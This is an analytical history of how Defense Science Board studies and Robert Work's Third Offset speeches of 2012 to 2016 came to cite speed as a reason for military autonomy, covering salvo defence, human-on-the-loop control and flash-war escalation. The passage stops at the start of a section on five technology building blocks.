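# Autonomy as a speed advantage in Defense Science Board studies and the Pentagon's Third Offset, 2012 to 2016

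## The documents, their authors and the two kinds of speed

Military autonomy means letting machines make decisions, as when a drone picks its own route, an air-defence battery works out which incoming rocket to shoot at, or software fends off an attack on a network. Between 2012 and 2016, two groups in and around the US Department of Defense argued that the American military should adopt more of it, and sooner. One was the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the department independent advice. The other was a small group of senior civilian officials, above all Robert Work, Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014, who led an effort called the Third Offset to regain a military lead over China and Russia. Both groups increasingly gave speed as a reason, arguing that machines can sense, decide and act faster than people and that rivals would have such machines too.

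These are the main texts, in order of date.

- July 2012: the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), from a task force that finished gathering information in October 2011.
- 15 November 2014: a memo in which Chuck Hagel, then Secretary of Defense, launched a "Defense Innovation Initiative", with a speech in California the same day. LaGrone (2014), in *Document*, published the text.
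- 28 January 2015: Work on what the offset meant for NATO, in Work and Palomeros (2015), *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*.
- September 2015: Work in London, on the shrinking American lead in guided weapons.
- November 2015: Work in California, on teams of humans and machines, as Freedberg (2015), in *Centaur Army*, reported.
- 14 December 2015: a long speech at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, printed as Work (2015), *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*.
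- May 2016: Work's short definition of the Third Offset, as a bet that AI and autonomy will bring a new era of human-machine teamwork, in Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016).
- June 2016: the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016).
- September 2016: Work on using machines to "buy back the time" for human decisions, in *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016). In the same remarks Work called it wrong to say that the Third Offset was about AI and autonomy.
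- 28 October 2016: a speech by Hagel's successor, Ash Carter, in Carter (2016), *The Path to an Innovative Future for Defense*.
- 5 December 2016: Work at the Brookings Institution, summarised in Brookings' *Technology and the Third Offset Foster Innovation*.

Hagel signed the memo, but CNAS's *After Hagel Exit, Innovation Drives Expected to Continue at Pentagon* (2014) credits the idea to Work. President Obama announced Hagel's resignation nine days after the California speech, which left Work to continue the effort.

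The board's second study and Work's speeches are not independent sources. The Pentagon commissioned the study in November 2014, the month of Hagel's memo. The board stopped gathering information in August 2015, and Work was citing the study's findings that December, six months before publication. Agreement between the two about speed is therefore probably weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

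### The Defense Science Board

The board had been advising on military technology since the late 1950s, according to Zenko's *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*. It was legally a federal advisory committee, which advises the government but has no power to make decisions. The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, commissioned the 2016 study, and the board addressed both reports to that office. Both carry the same disclaimer that their contents "do not necessarily represent the official position of the Department of Defense."

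So an under secretary could adopt the board's recommendations or set them aside. Policy, by contrast, can be binding. The clearest case is a directive on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and replaced in 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires developers of certain weapons to get approval from named senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Hagel's memo falls between recommendations and binding policy, since it told senior staff to start an initiative but set no rules for any weapon. Work's speeches were statements of intent from the department's second-ranking official.

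The board's instructions also limit what its conclusions can prove. The 2012 task force had to help the Pentagon find ways to use autonomy "more aggressively" and to anticipate vulnerabilities. The second study had to identify the scientific, engineering and policy problems that stood in the way of greater use. Neither group was asked whether the military should want more autonomy at all. The second study's co-chairs did report "potential perils" alongside the benefits, but a panel told to look for obstacles to greater use will tend to recommend removing them.

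The Defense Science Board no longer exists under that name. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth approved its merger with another panel into a Science and Technology Innovation Board, according to the War Department (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself.

### The first two offsets

An offset strategy uses a technological lead to make up for an opponent's advantage in numbers or position. The Third Offset followed two earlier ones, which Work often described.

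The first offset dates from the 1950s. When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, Soviet forces in Europe heavily outnumbered those of the West. Work and Palomeros give an estimate that NATO would have needed 92 divisions to have any chance of checking 175 Soviet ones. Eisenhower thought an army of that size would wreck the budget, and Europe, still rebuilding, could not supply it either. His "New Look" policy cut manpower and relied on nuclear weapons, including small ones for use on the battlefield. The policy made sense as long as the Soviet Union could not respond in kind. Once it had built a comparable arsenal, an American threat to meet a tank attack with nuclear weapons amounted to a threat to start a nuclear exchange, and by the 1970s Washington doubted that anyone believed it.

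The second offset was meant to stop the same attack without nuclear weapons. Soviet planners intended to send their forces in successive waves, accepting the loss of the first so that later ones could break through. NATO therefore had to hit the rear waves before they reached the front. A Pentagon research programme that began in 1973 recommended conventional weapons with "near-zero miss", so that accuracy could replace explosive power. From 1977 Defense Secretary Harold Brown and his research chief, William Perry, combined the components in a project named Assault Breaker. Airborne sensors would find the armoured columns, and ground-launched missiles would scatter anti-tank munitions over them. Robert Work dated the successful demonstration to 1982 in one speech and to 1977 in another. The US military first used the resulting weapons on a large scale against Iraq in 1991.

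It is doubtful how far this history supports a third attempt. "We've done this twice before. We know it works," Work said in December 2015. RAND's *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* is much more cautious. Nobody in the Eisenhower administration called its policy the First Offset, and only a few people, Brown among them, described the second as an offset at the time. The Warsaw Pact never invaded, so neither strategy was tested in the war it was meant for. On Iraq, RAND cites later research that stresses the Iraqi army's weakness and the coalition's logistics as well as the new weapons. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a former senior intelligence official, told RAND that Work used a "myth" to give people permission to think differently.

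Work described the first offset as relying on destructive power and the second on accuracy. Deciding faster than the enemy was not the main advantage in either account, and the idea has different origins.

### John Boyd and the operations cycle

John Boyd (1927–1997) was a US Air Force fighter pilot who retired as a colonel and then spent years giving long briefings on why armies win and lose. He began with the Korean War, where American F-86 pilots did well against the MiG-15, even though it could outclimb their aircraft. Boyd argued that the F-86 pilot could see more from the cockpit and switch more quickly from one manoeuvre to the next, so after a few exchanges the MiG pilot was reacting to a position the F-86 had already left.

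Boyd generalised this into a cycle of four steps, observe, orient, decide and act, which soldiers shorten to the "OODA loop". Suppose one side completes the cycle in two minutes and the other in five. The slower side acts at minute five on what it saw at minute zero, and by then its opponent has acted twice. If this goes on, the slower side's orders fit the situation less and less, and its commanders may become unable to make sense of events. Acting "inside" an opponent's cycle means finishing one's own before they can respond.

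Boyd's ideas about tempo don't require a computer, though AI later offered a new way to apply them. The Marine Corps drew on them for its 1989 manual *Warfighting*, and Work was a Marine officer in those years. His vocabulary also appears in the later texts. In 2016 the Defense Science Board wrote of acting "inside an adversary's operations cycle", and in a passage on cyber weapons it borrowed a fighter pilot's phrase, operating inside the enemy's "turning radius". Work told an Air Force audience that new technology would "change the human OODA loop", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry* reported.

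Short versions of Boyd's thinking tend to leave out the great weight he put on orienting, the step in which a person makes sense of what they have seen. A force that speeds up the other three steps but gets worse at this one will make its mistakes sooner.

### Decision speed and adoption speed

In its 2016 study the board wrote that speed matters "in two distinct dimensions". The first is decision speed, or how fast a force can sense, decide and act. The second is adoption speed, or how fast the Pentagon turns new technology into something troops use.

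The board's examples include civilian cases of both kinds of speed. The US payment card industry shows decision speed by checking more than 1,200 transactions a second and spotting fraudulent ones within 10 milliseconds. Amazon shows the other kind. When its warehouses became a bottleneck, it bought Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots, in 2012, and gained by putting robots that already existed to work.

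A military can make decisions faster without adopting new technology faster, and vice versa. Software that forecasts demand for spare parts could reach every base within a year without changing the pace of combat. A missile-defence computer that reacts in a fraction of a second could take fifteen years to buy. Fast decisions leave people less time to catch an error during a crisis. Fast adoption may put a system into service before anyone has tested it properly, and may push rivals to hurry as well.

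### Autonomy and the human role

In 2016 the board defined autonomy as the delegation of a decision to an entity that may act "within specific boundaries". It classed systems that follow fixed rules with no room for deviation as automated rather than autonomous. By that standard, a cruise control that holds a set speed is automated, while a car that finds its own way round a blocked road is autonomous. The 2012 task force used a looser concept of autonomy. It rejected the usual scales of "levels of autonomy" and asked how designers should divide tasks between person and computer.

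The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon more narrowly, as one that "can select and engage targets" without further intervention once someone has activated it (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The wording is still debated, and Tan (2026) proposed an update this July in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

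With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person supervises and can intervene. A bank has a human in the loop if it holds every large transfer until a clerk approves it. The clerk is on the loop if the software releases transfers while the clerk watches and can block one. Neither arrangement is much use for a 10-millisecond card check, which happens at machine speed, meaning faster than a human can follow or approve step by step. People can only set the rules beforehand and look at the results afterwards.

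The board used "on the loop" in a slightly unusual way. In its 2016 diagram, the person on the loop steps in to allow actions beyond the machine's designed limits, so the machine can exploit a new opportunity. Most people use the phrase for a supervisor who can stop the machine, which fits the Pentagon's category of "operator-supervised" weapons that operators can override. The distinction still matters. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI does so under human monitoring.

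### Unintended engagement, unintended escalation and flash war

An unintended engagement is a use of force against a target that the operators did not mean to attack. Guarding against such engagements has been Department of Defense policy since *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The causes that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes from the directive include coding errors, jamming and human error.

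Unintended escalation happens when a conflict starts, widens or intensifies without any political leader choosing it. It can result from an accident, a misread signal or a local commander's lawful decision to return fire.

In a flash war, automated systems rapidly escalate a conflict by reacting to each other. The name comes from stock market flash crashes, such as the one on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour while trading programs responded to one another.

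An unintended engagement can happen without widening a war. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Britain was an ally, and the war did not widen.

Autonomous weapons could also start a conflict while hitting only their authorised targets. For example, a ship's defences might jam a drone that has come too close. If the drone's owner has a system that treats jamming as the start of an attack, that system would fire on the ship, and the ship's defences would fire back at the launcher. Each machine would have hit only what its operators authorised it to hit, but two countries would be exchanging missiles. The core of the Pentagon's directive is a set of rules that keep weapons to their intended targets, and those rules would not prevent this exchange. The 2023 version also exempts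 cyberspace capabilities, although the board singled out cyber in 2016 as one of two fields where decision speed is critical.

The texts of 2012 to 2016 may have made speed the starting assumption for later official writing on escalation. If so, officials who later warned about flash wars were relying on a premise from Work and the board that American forces have to be faster. This account needs qualification, however, because speed plays only a small part in the 2012 study, and the Pentagon adopted its policy on unintended engagements two years before Hagel signed the memo.

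## The 2012 study: endurance, manpower and trust, with speed in a minor role

The 2012 study started with a March 2010 memo in which the Pentagon's under secretary in charge of buying weapons asked the Defense Science Board for a roadmap to the "battlefield potential" of autonomous systems. The number of deployed unmanned systems rose from 54 in 2001 to nearly 8,000 in 2011, and the under secretary worried that the military was limiting them by operating them like crewed ones. The memo set nine tasks, such as reducing the number of people that weapons need near the front and judging what autonomy would be worth to an enemy. None concerned deciding faster than an enemy. The under secretary wanted the potential realised "as rapidly and efficiently as possible", but this referred to how quickly the military adopted autonomous systems.

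Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of the Draper Laboratory chaired the task force. Its ten other members included four academics, three retired generals and admirals, and employees of Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems. One of the academics, David Woods of Ohio State University, had long studied failures in how people and automated systems work together. The members relied on briefings, site visits and published research. Defence contractors gave six of the 24 briefings, and most of the rest came from military offices that buy, study or operate unmanned systems, so few of the briefers had reason to doubt the value of autonomy.

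### Underused technology and distrustful operators

The main finding was that the military left autonomy "underutilized". Software could already take off and land a drone, plan its route and bring it home after it lost contact with its operator, but the services used these functions on only some aircraft. Soldiers often worked a small drone in pairs, one steering and the other watching raw video. The task force thought that software an ordinary laptop could run might let one part-time operator control several drones.

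The 2012 study identified poor design, uncoordinated research across the services, and the rush to get machines into Iraq and Afghanistan as problems. Spare parts were often unavailable and training was immature. No unmanned system had completed formal operational testing before troops received it. Many soldiers therefore learned to use the machines in combat, and some doubted that they would work as intended.

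Distrust got most of the attention when the study came out that September. Goldsmith (2012), in *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems*, a post on the legal blog Lawfare, quoted the reporter Spencer Ackerman on the "cloud of distrust and misunderstanding" around the Pentagon's robots. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) covered underuse, brittle designs and the shortage of analysts. Neither post mentions speed.

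The task force thought operators would trust a machine if they could see what it was doing and why, and if they had trained with it before going to war. In 2010 the Air Force's chief scientist had called for "certifiable trust", which meant finding ways to verify systems with a nearly infinite number of possible states. The task force thought such formal proof might be unnecessary, since the worst problems probably lie in assumptions nobody has written down. It preferred constant field trials, modeled on the driverless-car contests run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which teams went from failing a fairly simple desert course to driving in city conditions.

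### Endurance and manpower

In its covering letter, the board listed three benefits of unmanned systems, and speed was not among them. They were "potentially unlimited" persistence, less human exposure to danger and, with good design, a lighter mental load on operators. In an appendix on aircraft, the task force wrote that "the greatest operational attribute is endurance", while the greatest attribute for programme managers was affordability. A pilot in a cockpit lasts about 12 hours, but operators on the ground can change shifts in mid-flight, so a drone can "simply out-wait an adversary". The Navy likewise wanted unmanned submarines that could stay out for 30 to 70 days.

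The study's other main concern was how many people unmanned systems needed. The Air Force was running 57 combat air patrols, each of which kept an area under watch around the clock, and aimed for 65 by 2013. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol. At that rate, 65 patrols would take about 11,000 people, and the Air Force had called staffing its unmanned aircraft its most critical personnel problem. Nineteen analysts handled the output of each patrol, and the task force expected new wide-area cameras to raise that number to as many as 2,000. With budget cuts coming, the task force hoped autonomy would reduce these numbers.

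### Where speed appears

On the first page of the executive summary, the task force wrote that unmanned systems let forces enter hazardous environments, work at small scales, or "react at speeds and scales beyond human capability". *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, the briefing slides by Murphy and Shields (2012), lists speed third among seven ways to extend human reach, between action and persistence.

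About a dozen later passages touch on the subject. Most of them are about something other than out-deciding an enemy:

- Keeping the machine safe. A remote pilot often cannot react in time to avoid an obstacle, especially over a slow link, and software can probably detect a fault sooner than a person.
- Hitting a target before it disappears. Arming drones let the aircraft that had found someone also strike, without a handover.
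- Planning. Software can match dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets, or coordinate thousands of vehicles, faster than a staff can.
- Coping with a bad link. A remotely operated drone is slow to change its plan when the enemy does something new or the signal drops.

The second item is the most closely tied to combat, but autonomy contributed little to it. Putting a camera and a missile on the same aircraft is what saved time, while a person still decided whether to fire. The task force wanted to keep it that way, calling a human in the loop "essential" for decisions such as weapons release.

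The study comes closest to John Boyd's argument in its appendix on aircraft, where the task force encouraged more autonomy to reduce manpower and dependence on communications links, "while also reducing decision loop cycle time". The appendix lists this benefit last and does not explain it, and none of the formal recommendations aims at faster decisions. The task force gave far more attention to the speed of adoption. It wanted the services to buy autonomy software separately from the vehicle, own the code and upgrade it in increments of 18 months or less.

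The 2012 study never mentions escalation. The task force often discussed "unintended consequences", but it meant problems such as extra staff, avoidable collateral damage and systems that nobody used.

One likely reason is the kind of war the United States was fighting at the time. Insurgents had no air force and no means of competing with American machines on speed. Finding the people who planted roadside bombs meant watching a road for days. The task force acknowledged that nearly all experience with drones came from "benign threat environments with unchallenged air superiority", and that the next war might have different needs.

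### Why the task force rejected "levels of autonomy"

The task force defined autonomy as a capability that makes some action of a system "automatic or, within programmed boundaries, 'self-governing'". The definition covers anything a person delegates to the machine, including simple functions that the board classed as merely automated in 2016.

Much Pentagon planning at the time relied on numbered levels of autonomy, from full human control to full computer control. The idea came from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer whose early work for NASA offered terms for describing who was doing what at a given moment in a mission. The services had turned those terms into a series of stages and planned to advance through them toward greater autonomy.

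The task force had two main objections to ranking machines on a ladder of autonomy levels. First, one machine can be at several levels at once. A drone may steer itself between waypoints while one person points the camera and another must approve any missile launch, so it is highly autonomous in navigation and not at all in firing. The mix changes again when it lands. Second, engineers who aim for a higher level build cleverer functions for the computer and neglect the person working with it, so the machine copes badly with surprises and needs more staff to make up for it. The ladder also frightened commanders by suggesting a top level where machines act without limits. The task force replied that there are no fully autonomous systems, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers".

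The task force proposed replacing levels of autonomy with a framework in which designers look at a system in three ways. The first is by echelon, or who uses the function: the pilot or sensor operator, the team leader, or the mission commander. Most autonomy so far had gone to the pilot's job, though commanders had large planning and sorting tasks that suited computers. The second is by mission phase. Software might plan the route before take-off, watch for changes that make the plan obsolete during the flight, and land the aircraft at the end. The third is by trade-off. The task force compared autonomy to a balloon that expands what a system can do, and listed five trade-offs that can pop it.

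| Trade-off | Benefit | Unintended consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness: optimal performance or resilience | More precise results in situations the designers understood | Brittleness |
| Plans: efficiency or thoroughness | Balanced use of computing power | A system locked into the wrong plan |
| Impact: centralised or distributed control | Action at the right level of command | High cost of coordination |
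| Perspectives: local or global view | The right balance of area and detail | Data overload and slower decisions |
| Responsibility: short-term or long-term goals | Trust, with risks matched to priorities | Breakdown in collaboration |

The fourth row bears directly on speed, as the Predator drone shows. The Predator's camera gives a close view of a small area, and because the aircraft stays up so long, it collects a great deal of video that somebody has to watch. According to the task force, the extra data led to a 30% increase in the number of analysts, yet only 5% of what the Predator collected reached soldiers on foot. A commander looking at one close-up can also miss what is happening nearby, and has to work out slowly what a wider view would have shown at a glance. As a result, the people who depend on the aircraft may decide later than before, even though it does more.

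As a remedy, the task force suggested more autonomy at a different point in the chain, in software that picks out important events and connects the close-up to the wider picture. It gave no source for the 30% or the 5%, so both are best read as rough, but its reasoning doesn't depend on them. Automating one step speeds up a force only if that step was the slow one; otherwise the work piles up in front of the next person.

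The Predator also illustrates the last row of the table. The task force estimated that automating take-off and landing could cut its operating cost by 30%.

### Brittle systems and friendly fire

A brittle system works well in the situations its designers foresaw and fails suddenly in others. The task force thought many current designs were brittle, and its best-documented example was workload. Planners had expected drones to fly about 20 orbits for reconnaissance, but commanders came to demand 85, around the clock, and the military made up the difference by assigning more people. Ground robots could be stopped by simple means. Insurgents hid bombs in culverts under roads, and a cement block dropped in front of the opening was often enough to keep a robot out.

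The task force gave its gravest evidence in one sentence, writing that more autonomous platforms bring new ways to fail and that this "has been seen in friendly fire fatalities". Two footnotes support the claim, citing work by Robert Herz from 2010 on human factors in telling friend from foe, and John Hawley and Anna Mares (2012) on the lessons of the Patriot air-defence missile after the Second Gulf War. The task force did not name the Patriot in its own text, describe a shootdown or count the dead. Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado and, in early April, a US Navy F/A-18, killing the crews of both.

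This evidence shows that automated air defence has killed people on its own side. It doesn't show how often that happens, or how far software, training or firing rules were to blame. The task force did not connect the deaths to speed, although air defence crews have very little time to question the computer's output.

The study came closer to that problem when it discussed how many drones one person can supervise. A DARPA programme had shown a single operator controlling four aircraft, but only when everything went normally. Nobody had explored what happens if an aircraft fails or the situation suddenly changes. The task force called it a fallacy to compare the drone supervisor to an air traffic controller, as enthusiasts did, because a plane in trouble has a pilot aboard. A drone supervisor has to become the pilot at once, often with a poor view and little idea of what went wrong, and this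 is harder the more absorbed they were in something else. Any human on the loop has to catch up before intervening, and a faster machine leaves less time to do so.

### Drones in enemy hands

The task force devoted a chapter to a question from the 2010 memo, what autonomy might be worth to an adversary. It thought enemy drones might be the next "knowable" capability surprise, a threat the Pentagon could foresee and still be unprepared for. More than 50 countries had bought surveillance drones, and every major manufacturer for the Chinese military had a research centre for unmanned systems. The task force called China's progress "alarming", but conceded that data on Chinese production were almost non-existent, that any assessment was "bound to be speculative", and that China still seemed to be behind.

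The task force then worked through four kinds of conflict with a comparable power. Drones would change little in an attack on the continental United States, because the attacker would lack nearby bases. If American forces attacked the other country's homeland, its drones could find American aircraft carriers, and more autonomous ones would keep working after the Americans jammed their control links. In a regional war like Korea, the enemy could send large numbers of small drones from a sanctuary across the border. Short of war, long-range drones could track American ships and troop movements. Weaker opponents had the most to gain from drones. The task force wrote that merely filling the sky with cheap drones on random paths would be like putting a flock of geese at the end of a runway.

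The danger in all of these cases comes from numbers, low cost and persistence, and no scenario has an enemy machine winning because it decides faster. The case short of war would have been the natural place to ask whether unmanned patrols around another country's ships could start a fight, but the task force treated the patrols only as a military disadvantage once the fight began.

The study found little evidence that the Pentagon was planning for any of this. It recommended that intelligence agencies assess rivals' capabilities and intentions, and that special teams study how an adversary would respond to American systems. It also recommended that the services develop tactics against enemy drones and include them in war games, without assuming that the enemy would follow American rules. Finally, it called for more attention to the weaknesses of American drones, such as their vulnerability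 to jamming and cyberattack.

The chapter ends with a warning against "mirroring", or matching an enemy's machines with similar ones. The task force wrote that the best answer to an advanced enemy drone "might not be a more advanced US UxV" (its shorthand for any unmanned vehicle). It was not consistent about this, and elsewhere recommended giving priority to autonomous ground combat systems to counter those of an enemy. It also counted "overly restrictive rules of engagement" among America's self-imposed vulnerabilities, so the study's caution was mostly about machines that don't work, and much less about using force too readily.

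### Directive 3000.09

Four months later, on 21 November 2012, the Pentagon issued a binding policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes it as the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. Its stated aim was to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, wording that the Department of Defense kept in the 2023 version. The causes of failure that FAS quotes from it include breakdowns between human and machine, lost communications and enemy cyberattacks, all of which had also worried the task force. Unlike the task force's study, the directive came from the under secretary for policy. Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, led the working group that drafted it, according to the introduction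 to Scharre (2023).

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the policy passage reproduced by Wittes (2012) in *Pentagon Directive on "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"*. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects an Army colonel who said in 2021 that policy demanded a human within the decision cycle. Critics noticed at once that the directive permitted such weapons. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, read the text as a presumption that the United States would develop and use them under certain guidelines. The wording supports that reading, under which the directive told the military to make autonomous weapons reliable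 and left open how many to build and how fast they should act.

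## The Third Offset memo and speeches, 2014 and 2015: why speed became the answer

By 2014 the Pentagon's leaders were worried about opponents who, unlike the insurgents of Iraq and Afghanistan, could hit an American air base from hundreds of miles away. China and Russia had acquired precise long-range missiles, along with the radars, satellites and drones needed to find targets for them. The Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017) sums up the official fear that such weapons could keep American forces out of whole regions, which the Pentagon called the "anti-access/area denial" problem. An enemy would first stop American ships and aircraft from arriving, then inflict heavy losses on those that got through and tried to operate. RAND treats this as what defence planners perceived, and did not examine how far American intelligence agencies agreed.

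### The salvo problem

Most unguided shells and bombs miss, and they miss by more as the range grows, so an army has to fire many of them to destroy a target. A guided weapon corrects its course in flight and is about as accurate at its longest range as at its shortest. *20YY* (Work and Brimley 2014) dates the first combat use of guided weapons to 1943, when German bombers sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with radio-controlled bombs. Guided weapons still made up less than 10% of the munitions the US military used against Iraq in 1991, but nearly 65% in 2003.

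An attacker with accurate missiles mainly has to get past the defender's interceptors. The simplest way is to launch a salvo attack, firing more missiles at once than the defender can stop. For about two decades the United States was almost the only country that could do this on a large scale. In 2014 Work and Brimley thought this advantage was ending. Chinese ballistic missiles could already reach American bases throughout East Asia, and might soon reach Guam.

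In a hypothetical attack, an enemy fires 40 missiles at an air base, and the base's radar detects them five minutes before they land. If the crew takes 15 seconds to check each missile and approve a shot, it can handle only 20 before time runs out. A computer that takes one second per missile can handle all 40 in 40 seconds. But if the base has 60 interceptors ready and fires two at each missile to be reasonably sure of a hit, it can shoot at only 30 missiles, however fast the decisions are, and the other ten arrive unopposed.

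So automation helps the base a great deal, but only until the base runs out of interceptors. The base also has cheaper ways than autonomy to speed up a slow crew. It could add a second crew, which would double the number of approvals, or let one officer approve a whole group of shots at once.

The example also shows why cost worried people at least as much as time did. Work and Brimley estimated that each ballistic missile interceptor cost $10 million to $15 million, so the 60 shots would cost $600 million to $900 million. They called such exchanges a losing proposition over the long run. They proposed lasers and electromagnetic guns, which cost little per shot, and large numbers of cheap drones. According to RAND, the Pentagon later worked on a similar idea, very fast shells that its existing artillery could fire at incoming missiles.

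The case for taking people out of the firing decision depends on reaction time, and the public evidence on this was thin. In December 2015 Work said that air defences had less and less time to respond, but he gave no figures.

### Work and Brimley's *20YY*

Work and Shawn Brimley published their paper on 22 January 2014. Work was then running the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), after four years as Under Secretary of the Navy. Brimley, the center's director of studies, had worked on strategy at Obama's National Security Council. Four months later Work was Deputy Secretary of Defense. CNAS has since called the paper the "intellectual foundation" of the Third Offset.

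The title comes from a series of Pentagon war games in the 1990s, set in "20XX" to avoid arguments about the exact year. Players fought a large power whose guided weapons roughly matched America's, and concluded that attack would tend to beat defence. Work and Brimley thought the conditions in those games were now becoming real. They expected a later shift to war in which unmanned and increasingly autonomous machines did much of the fighting.

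Their main reasons were rising costs and a shrinking force. Pay and benefits for each active-duty service member had risen 57% between 2001 and 2012, and at the usual rate of growth, personnel costs could take 46% of the defence budget by 2021. New crewed aircraft and ships cost far more than the ones they replaced. The American military would therefore shrink, just as guided weapons made it easier to destroy what remained. Cheap machines "built to be lost in combat" could restore the numbers, and a swarm could keep operating after losing many of its members.

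Speed was a secondary benefit, though it mattered more than it had in 2012. Work and Brimley thought autonomy would be useful where reaction time is critical, where tasks are simple and predictable, or where the link to a human controller is fragile. They expected swarms to react much faster than human operators and to coordinate their movements better than crewed aircraft, with people still approving lethal attacks. The paper contains no experiment or war-game result that measures this advantage. Work and Brimley also made the common mistake of thinking that Pentagon policy required a human in the loop for offensive lethal force.

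The paper also discusses escalation. In September 2013 a Chinese military drone flew toward the Senkaku islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Japan sent up F-15 fighters, and the two governments exchanged threats. Work and Brimley wrote that crews of ships, submarines and aircraft had spent decades developing habits that kept such encounters under control, but that nothing similar existed for machines. They thought the chances of "miscalculation and inadvertent escalation" seemed quite high if unmanned or autonomous systems confronted each other in places like the South China Sea. They also expected the spread of guided weapons to strengthen the incentive to strike first, because each side could destroy the other's bases and ships if it fired its salvo in time.

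This was ten months before Hagel's memo, so the Third Offset's chief advocate had warned about escalation before the effort existed. The passage is short, however, and offers no remedy beyond developing "new norms of behavior". Despite the danger, the two authors urged the Pentagon to prepare at once, because they were convinced the change was coming anyway.

### Hagel's memo and speech

Hagel's memo of 15 November 2014 went to senior staff across the department. AIP's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014) reproduces its opening sentence, which announced "a broad, Department-wide initiative" to sustain American military superiority and improve business operations. The Foreign Policy Association's *Hagel, Pentagon say U.S. falling behind in warfare technology* quotes another line, that "American dominance in key warfighting domains is eroding". Hagel also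 used the phrase "third offset strategy" in the memo, according to ASMC, a professional society for people who manage military budgets. He put Work in charge, set up a new panel to direct the effort, and required quarterly progress reports.

Hagel wrote that the United States was losing its lead and had to find new ways to keep it. He did not mention autonomy or the speed of decisions in the passages that these accounts and RAND quote.

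In his speech in California the same day, Hagel said the department would look for breakthroughs in robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and 3D printing, according to The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014). Nextgov's *Hagel outlines DOD 'innovation initiative'* (2014) ties that list to one of the initiative's programmes, which would look a decade or more ahead. So at the launch of the Third Offset, autonomous systems were one of five research fields in one part of a much wider effort. The accounts of the speech don't mention machines outpacing people.

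Hagel also played down the importance of any particular technology. He said that combining new equipment with new ways of fighting was what had counted in the 1950s and 1970s. RAND finds a contradiction on this point throughout the effort. Work usually named AI and autonomy as the technologies that would restore the American lead, while other leaders, and sometimes Work himself, said only that innovation would produce something.

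### From buying faster to deciding faster

Work and Jean-Paul Palomeros, the French general in charge of NATO's command for modernising its forces, spoke in Washington on 28 January 2015, when the initiative was ten weeks old. Work said the American technological edge was "steadily eroding". He blamed 13 years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan, during which rivals had studied how American forces operated and looked for weaknesses.

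In this speech, Work listed autonomy as one of several technologies that commercial companies were developing. He often mentioned speed, but he meant the speed of adopting new technology. He complained that competitors stole American research through hacking and went straight to building the weapon. He compared them to farmers selling fresh crops at the market, while the Pentagon froze its food, shipped it a long way and served it when nobody knew how old it was.

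Work also thought that time would matter more than in the earlier offsets. In the 1950s and 1970s, the Pentagon could choose a technology it knew the Soviet Union would struggle to copy. Now there were several possible opponents, and anyone could buy much of what mattered from private companies. Any lead would be temporary, so the Pentagon had to prepare the next one in advance. Work wanted some technologies ready in about five years, others in the 2020s, and research under way for the 2030s.

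By November, autonomy had become central to the Third Offset. Pellerin (2015) reported Work saying that the big idea for deterrence was now collaboration between humans and machines. Work said this rested on the Defense Science Board's study of autonomy and a long-range research programme on how to fight a great power that had as many guided weapons as the United States and was fighting near its own territory.

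The board's study most likely explains the change. RAND reports that the study convinced Work that autonomy would be one of the key parts of any offset, perhaps the most important. RAND includes this in its account of Work's thinking between June and November 2014, but the Pentagon only commissioned the study that November, so the timing can't be quite right. The board must have influenced him in 2015, between the January speech and the ones at the end of the year.

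The most concrete evidence Work offered in his December speech that war was getting faster came from eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian commanders had told the Americans that they came under concentrated artillery fire within minutes of switching on their radios. Work took this as a sign of "the new speed of war, driven by automated battle networks". But he was describing a combination of good sensors, small drones and guns that were ready to fire. The example shows how dangerous an opponent can be when it fires within minutes of detecting a target, but not that a machine has to make the decision, because well-organised people can act that quickly.

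The rest of the evidence was weaker. Valery Gerasimov, Russia's chief of the general staff, had only predicted a fully robotic unit that could fight independently. A bank had forecast that smart machines would do 45% of manufacturing tasks by 2025, up from 10%. Members of the Defense Science Board's panel believed that AI had reached a turning point, though Work admitted that "we are unable to scientifically prove it".

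### The five building blocks

Work then listed five kinds of technology that the Third Offset would build on. Speed was his main reason for including part of one and a secondary reason for including another.

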